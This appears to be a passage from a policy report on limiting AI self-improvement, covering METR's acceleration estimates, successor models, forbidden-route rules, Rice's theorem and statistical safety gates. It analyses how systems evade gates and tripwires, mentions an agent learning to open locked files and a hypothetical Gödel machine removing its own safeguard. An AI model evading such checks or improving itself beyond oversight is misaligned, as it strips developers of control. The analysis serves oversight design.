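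AI may not have caused the whole increase. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the increase, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. METR calls the percentage very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

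People can speed up progress without AI's help. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. These models were already in use during METR's comparison period, so they do not easily explain a further doubling, but they show how much one new training method can speed up progress. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains it could identify behind a large jump in ability with its Claude Mythos Preview model came from human research. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the models of the time.

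The estimate has also risen with newer models. Mowshowitz says the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, which leaves a doubling possible. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz thinks that, from the public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the trend. So the best evidence of a lasting acceleration comes from models that outsiders cannot test.

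Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning either, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, took out most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied in a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

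The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress at work that is harder to measure. METR also says that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. I still take the acceleration seriously, but I treat the share due to AI as an informed guess.

### When the process sustains itself

A doubled pace could be a one-off gain, like giving every engineer a faster computer, or the start of a process in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) set out the difference mathematically in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They call the second case a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI can keep speeding up its own progress without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

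Their basic model has two main quantities. *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. *C* is the capability of the models. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help people find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe each link with an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if

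*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

where *a* is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate of finding new ones, *b* is the effect of model capability on that rate, and *c* is the effect of better algorithms on capability. Economists usually find that *a* is well below 1, because the easiest discoveries come first.

Suppose *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5. The total is 0.8, so the percentage rate of progress gradually falls unless the company adds people or computers. If models became twice as useful in research, *b* would be 1.6 and the total would be 1.2. Progress would speed up even with the same number of staff and chips, at least until one of the elasticities fell.

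Cunningham and colleagues also calculate that each one-point rise on the Epoch index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9 per cent since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, a 9 per cent gain compounds to about 2.4 times the productivity, and a 15 per cent gain to about 4 times. They conclude that the process is probably not self-sustaining yet, but that the effect has been growing and could cross the threshold soon. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

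This doesn't contradict METR's finding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that progress can be fast without amplifying itself, and that a process can begin to amplify itself before anyone sees it speed up. Improvements shared between companies can make the whole field self-amplifying when no single company is, so an inspector who checked each company separately might find nothing unusual.

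### How long a generation takes

Even a strong feedback loop takes time to complete each cycle. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the interval between generations of models the "generation time". It depends on how long developers take to find improvements and to train a new model that uses them.

Suppose a company spends nine months on research and then three months on training, so each generation takes a year. If AI makes the research twice as fast, research takes four and a half months and training still takes three, for a total of seven and a half months rather than six. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the total falls to 3.9 months, but it can't fall below three unless the company shortens the training too.

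A company can shorten retraining by accepting a smaller improvement. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) points out that a company whose algorithms become twice as efficient can train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. Forethought estimates that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Halving the training time as well would take a sixth doubling. Retraining would therefore slow the acceleration by only about 20 per cent, if companies shortened their training runs gradually.

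If AI took over research suddenly, while training was still slow, the delay would be much longer. The table gives the number of months capabilities take to go to infinity in Forethought's simple spreadsheet model, though in reality they would reach some limit first.

| Doublings in efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | Initial training run of 30 days | Initial training run of 100 days |
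|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Forethought published these results as a rough research note, so the exact dates are too uncertain to plan around. The comparison between columns is more useful. Slow training gives people time to examine one generation of models before the next arrives, and a mandatory waiting period could preserve some of that time if training became faster. But developers can improve a model's tools, prompts and running speed without retraining it from scratch, so a waiting period would not stop all progress.

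A long wait before release would not be enough of a safeguard if the company was already using the model internally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models that were already helping with the company's work. A test just before public release could therefore come too late to control a model's part in building its successor. The training runs may have overlapped, so the dates do not show that each generation takes only a month or two.

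### The case for "lossy" self-improvement

Lambert accepts that models now help to improve models, but doubts that this will lead to an intelligence explosion. He calls the process "lossy self-improvement" because he expects some of the benefit to be lost in each round. He says recursive self-improvement would require that models can keep building better models, that each generation brings a larger gain than the last, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency.

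Lambert thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can work to improve a single measure, such as error rate, but a good researcher has to combine many ideas without making the model worse at something else. He compares the present excitement to that about "AutoML", a field that tried to automate the choice of network designs and settings. He was a doctoral student at the time, and AutoML never changed his job. But language models can do far more than AutoML tools could, so the failure of those tools is only modest evidence about what will happen now.

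He also expects diminishing returns from large numbers of agents. A researcher may get a lot done with three or four agents, and a few people can manage thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Similar models also tend to have similar ideas. Brilliantov and colleagues saw something like this on a small scale, when three copies of an agent that could message each other did worse than one.

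The last obstacle is that companies have limited computers and money, and people argue over how to use them. An agent with a promising idea may have to wait while managers decide whether the idea deserves a billion dollars' worth of chips. Cunningham and colleagues list experimental computing, data and human judgement among the possible bottlenecks. They add that progress in algorithms has historically depended on growth in computing power, and that shortages of electricity or capital could slow this growth.

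Such bottlenecks would explain why the people who use AI report much larger gains than the company as a whole. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain need not speed up the whole company. But suppose the figure was right for 55 per cent of the work needed to improve a model, and that the other 45 per cent went no faster. The overall speed-up would be

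1 / (0.45 + 0.55 / 12) ≈ 2.0

This calculation uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that Lambert also cites. It shows that a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company, but it doesn't establish that 55 per cent is the right share. If the share rose to 80 per cent, the company would work 3.75 times as fast.

METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, which counts against Lambert's view. But METR changed its mind several times about particular bottlenecks and says it is not confident in the result, and Anthropic removed the analysis from the public version. Lambert expected 2026 to feel like a huge step as companies used AI to make the easier improvements, so a year of rapid progress fits his view as well as the opposing one. If the pace keeps rising after the easy improvements have run out,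 his view will be much harder to defend.

The case for the safeguard does not depend much on this dispute. Lambert expects steady improvement where others expect an explosion, but a model that improves steadily can still become dangerous. If Lambert is right, people will still need to test each generation, though they will have more time to do so.

### Why a ban on "self"-improvement misses successors

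Suppose a law forbids AI systems from improving themselves. A company uses Model 1 to write the training code for Model 2, then uses Model 2 to design experiments for Model 3. Each model's own weights stay the same, so the company has obeyed the law, but after three generations it has a system far more capable than anything it tested at the beginning.

The law could instead forbid an AI system to build its successor without human involvement. But a company could comply by having one employee approve each decision, whether or not she understood it. It might not even need to do this, because AI can speed up research considerably before the work is fully automated. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking this possibility. By November, METR was reporting that AI had sped up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people,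 which a ban on full automation would still allow.

A ban on all AI help would stop ordinary research, while a partial limit would need a measure of AI's contribution, and the available measures give different results. If the law allowed AI to do up to half the work, Anthropic would be over the limit by the share of its merged code that AI writes, but under it by the share of research that Claude leads. There is also no good way to divide a discovery into percentages when a person suggests an experiment, a model improves the design and writes the program, and the person then notices something odd in the results.

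Limits on measured abilities, like those for the office agent, avoid this problem, because a tester does not need to know who wrote the successor's training code. Those limits would have to apply before the company used the model to help develop the next generation. Records of AI's contribution would still be useful as a warning that the next model might arrive sooner than expected.

### Passing a guarantee to the next generation

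Testing every generation is expensive, so it would help if some assurance about one model carried over to its successor. A test result does not carry over by itself, because it applies only to the weights that were tested. Training every generation on the same written rules does not guarantee the same goals, because a system may not learn the goal its developers meant to teach, as Salib's example of the keys and chests showed. A promise from the old model, even a sincere one, would not bind the new one.

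International relations has a similar problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rival countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two of the difficulties they describe also apply to successive AI models.

They call one of these the "type shift" problem. Rivals may believe that a government has peaceful intentions today, but its leaders may be replaced or come to want different things. A new model is like a complete change of leadership, even if it has the same name and written rules. The other difficulty is the "power shift" problem. A country's restraint when it is weak may be weak evidence of how it would behave if nobody could stop it. In the same way, a model that never steals when it would probably fail provides little evidence about a successor that would probably succeed.

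Small risks at each step also add up. Suppose that each new generation has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the good behaviour of the one before, and that nobody detects or corrects a failure. The chance that the behaviour survives ten generations is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Reaching this point would take a decade with yearly generations, but only ten months with monthly ones. Careful testing can improve the odds by catching a bad generation before it trains another. But if the old model does the testing, it may miss the faults it passed on.

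Patell and Guest distinguish signals of good intentions from "foreclosure guarantees", which make the harmful action very difficult or impossible. Foreclosure guarantees are more promising to carry from one generation to the next because they do not require the successor to share its predecessor's aims. The accountancy firm's bank, for example, could refuse any payment that two people had not approved, whichever model prepared the invoice. That rule would protect the firm from a new agent with worse objectives, unless the agent had learned to imitate both people convincingly on the telephone.

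## Why a list of forbidden routes is hard to complete

The simplest way to restrict self-improvement would be to list the routes by which a system could become more capable and forbid each one. A lawmaker might start with four rules: no changes to the weights after testing, no running of code the system wrote, no memory kept between tasks, and no work on successors. The table compares each rule with the routes described so far.

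| Rule | Examples and notes | Tools and scaffold | More computing time | Weight changes in use | Retraining and successors | Useful work it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight updates | Misses | Misses | Misses | Stops | Misses, because a successor is a new system | Nightly learning from approved work |
| No self-written code | Misses | Stops the system's own changes; misses tools that people add | Misses | Misses training that the developer's software runs | Stops training code written by models; misses code written by people | Testing programs, writing spreadsheet scripts |
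| No lasting memory | Stops stored notes; misses examples in the current context | Stops saved tools; misses tools that people add | Misses | Stops, if learned weights count as memory | Misses | Remembering Mr Hall's room or a client's address |
| No work on successors | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Stops help from models; misses work by people alone | Much AI research, including safety tests of the next model |

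A developer could obey all four rules and still paste a manual into the system's instructions, connect the system to new tools, rent ten times as many computers, or have its own staff train a better model.

The first rule has the strongest case. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that unlimited improvement would require changes to the weights or the network's design. But it warns against taking frozen weights as evidence that improvement will level off. That depends on whether the range of programs an agent can reach stays fixed or keeps growing, and an agent that writes its own tools during a task may be extending that range.

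A ban on self-written code would deal with such an agent, but it would also forbid a lot of safety testing. For example, Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing frontier models, includes an agent that can write and run programs.

The rule about successors is also too broad. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that greater AI involvement in research does not by itself show that each round of improvement is helping to produce the next. A model that checks its successor's training data for errors would break the rule, even though it might be making the successor safer.

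### Blocking one route favours the next

If the lawmaker adds rules to fill the gaps, they may run into what the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a system whose top-ranked action is objectionable. Its designers add a penalty that they think covers everything wrong with that action. The system may then choose the most similar action that avoids the penalty. For example, if designers tell a system to make people happy and forbid it to give them heroin, it may well find another drug with much the same effect.

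The problem arises only in some settings. In noughts and crosses, someone who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none of them amounts to the same move. Chess has far too many positions to check, but a programmer can define checkmate exactly, so the program doesn't need a growing list of bad positions. According to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, the problem is likely to recur when something is searching for ways to reach a goal, there are too many similar options to list, and the designers cannot say exactly what they value.

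All three conditions hold for self-improvement, and the search for other routes can happen outside the AI system. If a law forbids a company that sells booking assistants to retrain them every night, its engineers will try to improve them with longer notes instead. Businesses often respond to a new law by switching to something that only just complies. Evolution can also get around a rule, without any intent. Carlsmith cites a simulation in which a researcher deleted digital organisms that reproduced too fast, and they evolved to pass his test without slowing down elsewhere, then did so again after he changed the test. So the argument holds even if Gans and Salib are right that AI systems would have little desire to improve themselves.

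An incomplete ban can still limit improvement. Suppose nightly retraining would raise the clinic assistant's success with insurance claims by 10 percentage points, better notes would raise it by 8, and a new tool by 3. If the developer can use only one of them, banning retraining reduces the possible gain by 2 points, and banning both retraining and notes reduces it by 7. The reduction is the difference between the best route and the best one still allowed, and it may be large. In the software tests described earlier, switching to a newer Claude model raised the score much more than a better scaffold had, so a developer who could only improve the scaffold would have gained much less.

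### Useful learning and dangerous learning

A rule that forbids a mechanism, such as weight updates, also stops any useful learning that happens through it. The accountancy firm's agent got better at opening locked files because it was learning to write scripts for spreadsheets, which was its job. The training software has no setting that separates the two skills.

The overlap is partial. Learning a client's address does not make an agent better at breaking into files, and the tests of ReasoningBank gave only weak evidence that an agent's lessons carry over to unfamiliar work. But Zhao and colleagues' agents completed more harmful tasks after gathering experience only from harmless ones, so a lawmaker could not assume that learning from harmless material is safe.

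Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers an early version of this safeguard called "stunting", which means deliberately limiting an AI's abilities, for example by running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory or restricting its data. According to John Danaher's summary of the chapter for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom worried that too much stunting would leave developers with ordinary dumb software, while too little might let the AI overcome the handicap. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's discussion of the same chapter, comes closer to the present safeguard when it says that it is hard to keep an AI useful while preventing it from improving itself out of its developers' control.

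Bostrom doubted that restricting an AI's data to one subject would prevent it from planning, say, a robbery. Even if the data covered only peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, facts about them may imply other facts or matter to other fields in ways the developers have not noticed. A very intelligent system might also work out a good deal by reasoning alone.

One member of the reading group proposed preventing self-improvement by having a monitoring system censor taboo subjects before the AI could learn about them. The list included weapons, lying, genetics, chip design and structured programming languages. Another member objected that understanding structure is probably part of general intelligence, and that an AI barred from its own code might build something cleverer in its memory. The first member agreed that such an AI would be of limited use but thought it would make an excellent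 service robot.

That assessment seems fair, and it suggests that the dilemma is worse for some jobs than for others. Bostrom was thinking of a superintelligent system. The dental assistant is far less capable, and booking appointments well takes much less skill than breaking into a bank. There is almost no such gap for an assistant whose job is to find security flaws, because the job requires the skill that testers fear.

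Carlsmith adds that several specialised systems, if suitably coordinated, could act like one general system. A rule that limits each system to a narrow subject would therefore also have to cover the connections between them.

### Small changes that add up

A lawmaker might exempt trivial improvements. Suppose the law ignores any update that makes a system no more than 1 per cent faster at finding flaws in software. At Cursor's pace, a company could release 400 such updates in about three months. If each one brought the full 1 per cent, the system would end up

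1.01⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 53

times as fast. Real gains would probably shrink long before then, but just 70 such updates would double its speed.

This is the easiest of the problems to fix, because the law could limit the total gain since the original test. But changes can also combine in ways that a running total doesn't show. Suppose the dental assistant receives a tool that reads patients' records and, a month later, a tool that sends email to any address. Each is harmless alone, but the assistant can use them together to send a patient's records to a stranger. Twenty optional changes allow about a million combinations, but the developer has to test only the one it is about to use, and test again after every change.

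Changes also differ in how much of the system they affect. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026), which discusses AI systems for scientific research, says that a script written for one task affects only that task, whereas a change to the system's permissions or to the way it judges success can reshape the whole system. It recommends testing updates both separately and inside the whole system. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes improvements that stay local, those that persist, and those that affect later updates. A ban on lasting memory treats a note about Mr Hall's room the same as a note on how to write better notes, even though the second can affect later updates.

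A running total also depends on measuring the right thing. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that a chain of updates can raise a system's score on a limited test at every step while its true performance falls at every step. For instance, each update might teach an agent to answer one more of a test's 100 questions but make it fail at two more tasks that the test leaves out. After 30 updates, it would score 30 points higher but fail at 60 more tasks. The proof does not show that this usually happens.

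### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, from the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, implies that no program can always determine correctly whether a proposed change would make an AI system dangerous. If such a program existed, the law might not need a list of forbidden routes.

The theorem concerns what programs do, not their text. Checking whether a program contains the word "delete" is easy, but no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it would ever delete a file. The same is true of every other property of behaviour, except those that all programs share or that none has.

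Alan Turing proved that no program can always predict whether another program will eventually stop. (If one could, somebody could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite.) Suppose the instruction "then open the safe" is added to any program that only works on a puzzle and stops when it solves it. The new program is safe only if it never solves the puzzle. A perfect safety checker could therefore predict whether the original program stops, so no such checker can exist.

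*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Mathematicians believe that no such number exists (Goldbach's conjecture), but nobody has proved it. So nobody can currently certify that the program is safe, although Pérez-Acle ran it on every even number up to 2,000,004 and the safe stayed shut.

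He then asks whether a list of permitted programs and a list of forbidden programs could together classify every program correctly if a machine had to be able to check the evidence for each entry. They could not do so for a rule such as "never open the safe", because watching a program run will eventually expose any violation but cannot confirm that every safe program is safe. For a rule against revealing a secret, as he defines it, neither list can be exact. Longer lists do not solve the problem, because any list that admits only safe programs omits a safe program about as long as the list itself.

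Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. Whether a system's safety would survive its next change is a property of its behaviour, so no algorithm can settle the question for every system in advance. He notes that this does not show self-modifying systems to be unsafe. But he goes too far in concluding that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. A booking program that updates its list of public holidays every night and contains no command for sending money is a counterexample, because we can prove that it will never pay a bill even though its answers keep changing.

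Rice's theorem shows only that no single method works for all programs. People can still prove things about a particular program, or require programs to take a form that makes proof easy. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that restricted systems and properties may not be hard to verify. Some operating systems already use a checker that admits an extension only if it can prove the extension safe. The checker also rejects some harmless extensions, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

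Real computers also have limited time and memory. If a program may run for only a million steps, a checker can run it for a million steps and observe what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that, for some programs, a checker that is always right must spend nearly the whole time limit doing this, so the method can be impractically slow. Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking one finite machine provides no information about the different machine it may turn itself into.

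Hard cases seem to be rare among programs that nobody designed to be hard. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. An 8-step test missed up to 30 per cent of the unsafe programs, depending on program length, but tests of 128 steps or more missed none. However, programs written to defeat a particular checker got past every checker that did not run them for the full time limit. He cautions that these figures are not evidence of how real AI agents behave.

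For a large neural network, a bigger obstacle than Rice's theorem is that developers understand very little about how billions of weights produce a reply. The theorem would not prevent a proof that one particular network cannot plan a burglary, but developers would hardly know how to begin one.

### Better ways to write the rule

A law could instead permit only the changes on a list. *Nearest unblocked strategy* favours this approach, which is a strong answer to the problem of substitution because it forbids from the start any route that nobody thought of. Pérez-Acle shows that such a list need not classify every program. It has to include everything the checker must allow and nothing the checker must refuse, but it can omit the rest.

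The clinic could apply this to its assistant's notes by replacing free text with a form that has boxes for the patient's preferred room, language and time of day. Mr Hall would still get his ground-floor room, but the assistant would have no space to write a manual on defeating passwords.

The drawback of a simple permitted list is that it excludes a lot of harmless activity. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of a very small kind. A list that admitted only machines with no instruction to open the safe never let in a bad one, but it admitted 71.9 per cent of the harmless machines with three internal states and only 47.3 per cent of those with five. Permitted lists also work badly for changes to a network's weights, because a single entry such as "nightly training on approved invoices" could cover almost any change in what the network can do.

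A law could instead stop only large or fast gains. One of the "tripwires" Bostrom discusses is to test an AI's abilities regularly and shut it down if it shows a new ability, improves unusually quickly or comes close to a dangerous level. He worried that an advanced AI might get around the tripwires, and that developers might weaken them after too many interruptions. Closeness to a dangerous level is a more useful trigger than the size or speed of a gain, because a slight improvement in hacking may be enough to get Bob into the bank, while a huge improvement in reading dental X-rays threatens nobody.

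That is a reason to limit measured abilities rather than forbid routes, as suggested for the accountancy firm's agent, perhaps with a ceiling of 10 per cent on the locked-files test. Someone still has to list the dangerous abilities, and may leave one out. But this list should be much shorter than a list of routes, since many routes lead to the same few abilities, such as hacking and persuasion.

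Pérez-Acle recommends wording a rule so that it requires something a system visibly does, because a finite record can confirm it. For example, a record can confirm that an agent took the locked-files test on Monday and scored below 10 per cent, but not that it will never become a better hacker. The value of that score depends on how well the test measures hacking ability.

Finally, developers could combine several imperfect measures. If three checks each miss 20 per cent of dangerous changes, and their failures are unrelated, the share that gets past all three is

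0.2³ = 0.008

or less than 1 per cent. Failures are often related, though. If all three checks use the same test questions, and 5 per cent of dangerous changes affect only abilities that the questions leave out, then at least 5 per cent will get through, however many similar checks the developers add. A company or system searching for an unblocked route would tend to find that gap. It therefore helps to combine measures that work in different ways. The accountancy firm could restrict what its agent stores, test it on locked files and keep the bank's rule that two people must approve each payment.

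## Checking each change before it is accepted

The system or its developer proposes a change, and a gate accepts or rejects it before it takes effect, so the developer does not have to list the forbidden routes in advance. For example, the dental assistant might write itself a new rule for handling late cancellations. The scaffold would add the rule to the assistant's instructions only if a copy of the assistant with the rule did better on a set of test bookings and still refused to read out other patients' records.

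Deciding how much evidence to require for each change is difficult. Stricter requirements keep out more bad changes, but if they are too strict, the system hardly improves.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed requiring a mathematical proof before a program changes its own code. His *Gödel Machines* describes a program that starts with a proof searcher and a list of axioms about its hardware, its own code, its goal and whatever its designers know about its surroundings. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the code and a proof that the rewrite would serve the goal. When it finds both, the program rewrites itself.

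The proof must also cover the alternatives. Suppose a chess program finds a way to make its search 10 per cent faster. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* explains, the program must prove that switching now is better than letting the proof searcher continue and perhaps switching to something else later. This is why Schmidhuber can call every accepted rewrite globally optimal.

"Optimal" means best for the goal the designers wrote down, assuming the axioms are true. A Gödel machine built to make paperclips would accept a plan for seizing a steelworks if it proved that the plan served that goal. It could also remove its own gate, since Schmidhuber says in *2006* (2007), an essay on the history and future of AI, that even a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher can be optimal.

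The Gödel machine has remained mostly theoretical because the proofs are so hard to obtain. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the obstacle is modelling a complex learning system and then proving something about it, not uncertainty itself, since a proof can be about probabilities. To show that a new note would help the dental assistant, for example, the proof searcher would need axioms about how patients write emails and how billions of weights turn those emails into bookings.

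### Accepting changes on test results

Practical gates rely on tests instead. A "greedy" gate accepts any change that raises the system's score on a fixed set of questions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) examined this gate on two reading tests and a programming test, using agents that revised their own prompts, memory and workflows over 30 rounds while their weights stayed fixed. On average, 46 per cent of the changes the gate accepted brought no improvement on a separate set of questions. Some of these changes had passed by luck, and others may have suited only the questions that the gate kept reusing.

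Repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad change will be accepted. If a check misses 1 per cent of bad changes, a system that proposes 100 of them has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

Wu and colleagues deal with this by fixing the total chance of error in advance and spending it test by test. With a total of 5 per cent, the chance of accepting a worthless change on attempt *k* can be at most

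0.05 / (*k*(*k* + 1))

That is 2.5 per cent on the first attempt and 0.045 per cent on the tenth. The sum never exceeds 5 per cent, however many attempts there are.

The test works like a series of bets. In one of their simulations, the gate starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.2 each time the new version beats the old one, and multiplies it by 0.8 each time it loses. If the new version is no better, the score has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40, so 40 is the pass mark for the first attempt. Reaching it takes at least 21 wins. By the tenth attempt the pass mark is 2,200, which takes at least 43 wins to reach.

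Real improvements therefore become less likely to pass over time. Wu and colleagues considered a new version that wins 55 per cent of comparisons, with at most 512 comparisons per attempt. They calculated that it has a 24 per cent chance of passing on the first attempt, 5 per cent on the tenth and 1 per cent on the fortieth. When Gao and colleagues tried two gates that limited the total chance of error in this way, one accepted none of its 900 proposals and the other accepted three.

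Gao and colleagues' own gate, TRUST, limits the proportion of accepted changes that are harmful, rather than the chance of ever accepting one. Each accepted change allows the gate some further error, so its standard need not keep rising. On average, only 2.8 per cent of the changes it accepted brought no improvement. It also rejected most of the real improvements, but the agents still gained 24.8 points on average, compared with 23.6 under the greedy gate.

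The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the experiment's settings, it allows up to 30 per cent of accepted changes to lower the agent's true score by 10 points or more. The tests also measured only how well the agents answered questions and wrote programs. An agent could improve at both while becoming more willing to write malware, and the gate would accept the change.

### Scrivens's impossibility theorem

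Wu and colleagues' gate becomes stricter with every attempt, and Scrivens (2026) argues in the preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that most safety gates face a similar problem. Scrivens considers a system that proposes successive changes to its own weights. At step *n*, the gate would accept a share δₙ of unsafe changes (the false acceptance rate) and a share TPRₙ of safe changes (the true positive rate).

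Scrivens sets two conditions for safe self-improvement:

- δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite.
- TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite.

The first condition limits the total risk. A gate that always lets through 1 per cent of unsafe changes fails it, because the gate will almost certainly accept one eventually if unsafe proposals keep coming. The second condition rules out a gate that is safe only because it rejects everything. It is less demanding than it sounds, because Scrivens counts every safe change, including those that do not improve the system.

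The main theorem covers gates that classify changes by measured features, such as scores on a safety test. It assumes safe and unsafe changes overlap on those features, so that no range of scores contains only safe changes. It also assumes the allowed false acceptance rate falls at least as fast as *c*/*n*ᵖ, where *c* is a constant and *p* is greater than 1. Under these assumptions, no such gate can meet both conditions.

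The reason is that a gate can reject nearly all unsafe changes only by setting a pass mark that nearly all safe ones miss as well. Scrivens expresses this as

TPRₙ ≤ *C* × δₙ^β

where *C* and β depend on how much the two groups overlap, and β is between 0 and 1. The proof shows that β can be close enough to 1 for the right-hand side to have a finite sum. The true positive rates then have a finite sum too, which breaks the second condition.

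### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a gate gives each change a safety score. The scores of safe and unsafe changes follow normal (bell-shaped) curves of the same width, with averages one standard deviation apart. The developer allows a false acceptance rate of 0.01 divided by *n*² at step *n*.

At step 1, the gate may accept 1 per cent of unsafe changes, which puts the pass mark 2.33 standard deviations above the unsafe average. That is 1.33 above the safe average, and about 9 per cent of safe changes score higher. In general,

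TPRₙ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δₙ) + 1)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

| Step | Unsafe changes accepted | Safe changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.33% |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.009% |

Even if every proposal were unsafe, the chance that the gate would ever accept one would be at most 1.6 per cent. But if the system proposed a safe change at every step for ever, the gate would accept a total of about 0.25 changes on average, so it would probably never accept any.

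A larger risk allowance doesn't help much. Scrivens calculates that for the same two curves, with a million proposals and a total allowance of 1, a gate could accept at most about 87 safe changes. An allowance of 1 is not very cautious, since the gate would accept one unsafe change on average if all the proposals were unsafe.

The overlap can be far worse than in this example. Scrivens reports gaps of only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations in three simulated or physical control systems. With a gap of 0.09, a gate would do little better than chance, accepting about 1.3 per cent of safe changes if it let through 1 per cent of unsafe ones.

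### How much the theorem rules out

Scrivens's paper is a single-author preprint, and much of its experimental evidence is in a companion paper, also by Scrivens. Scrivens says that the inequality is standard, the proof is short, and the contribution is mainly the way the paper frames the problem. The theorem's practical importance depends on whether real gates satisfy its assumptions.

Scrivens notes that the theorem does not apply if the features separate safe changes from unsafe ones perfectly, and may not apply if the system chooses from a fixed list of changes. The theorem also does not cover allowances that fall very slowly, such as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), although the limit on any finite number of proposals still holds. A developer who plans fewer than 100 updates and can accept a fairly generous allowance may find an ordinary gate good enough.

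More testing can also get around the theorem, which assumes that the overlap between safe and unsafe changes stays the same. In the worked example, averaging 25 independent tests would widen the gap from one standard deviation to five, and the gate would then accept about 60 per cent of safe changes at step 100 instead of 0.009 per cent. At step one million, 59 tests would be enough for the gate to accept half of them. Wu and colleagues also prove that some gates that gather a bounded amount of evidence on each attempt will accept only a finite number of changes. They explicitly do not conclude that every safe system must stop improving.

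Extra tests remove only random error, however, and cannot reveal a fault that none of the questions touches on.

### Proving that small changes are safe

Scrivens's own solution is to return to proof, but to prove something much simpler than a Gödel machine would. Suppose testers have shown that a warehouse robot always stays at least 10 centimetres from the shelves on a set of routes. They can also prove that moving its weights by a distance of 1 shifts its path by at most 50 centimetres. Any new version within a distance of 10/50 = 0.2 of the tested one must then be safe on those routes. In general, the gate accepts every change within a radius of

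*r* = *m* / *L*

where *m* is the safety margin and *L* is the most that the behaviour can shift per unit of change in the weights. These versions form a ball around the tested one, and the gate only has to measure a distance. Scrivens tried this on a controller with 240 adjustable numbers, and all 200 of the new versions tested inside the ball were safe.

Scrivens concludes that safety gates should verify changes rather than classify them, but a classifier that used distance from the tested version as its feature would do equally well. This is because the ball around the tested version contains only safe changes, which the theorem's overlap assumption rules out. The more useful conclusion is that developers should look for a region where all changes are safe, and that proof is one way to find it.

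The ball also limits how far the system can change. In Scrivens's comparison, a classifier could accept 87 safe changes in a million proposals, and a verifier could accept about 500,000. All 500,000 would lie within the same short distance of the original, so they might amount to very little improvement. To go further, the developer would have to verify a new version and draw a new ball around it.

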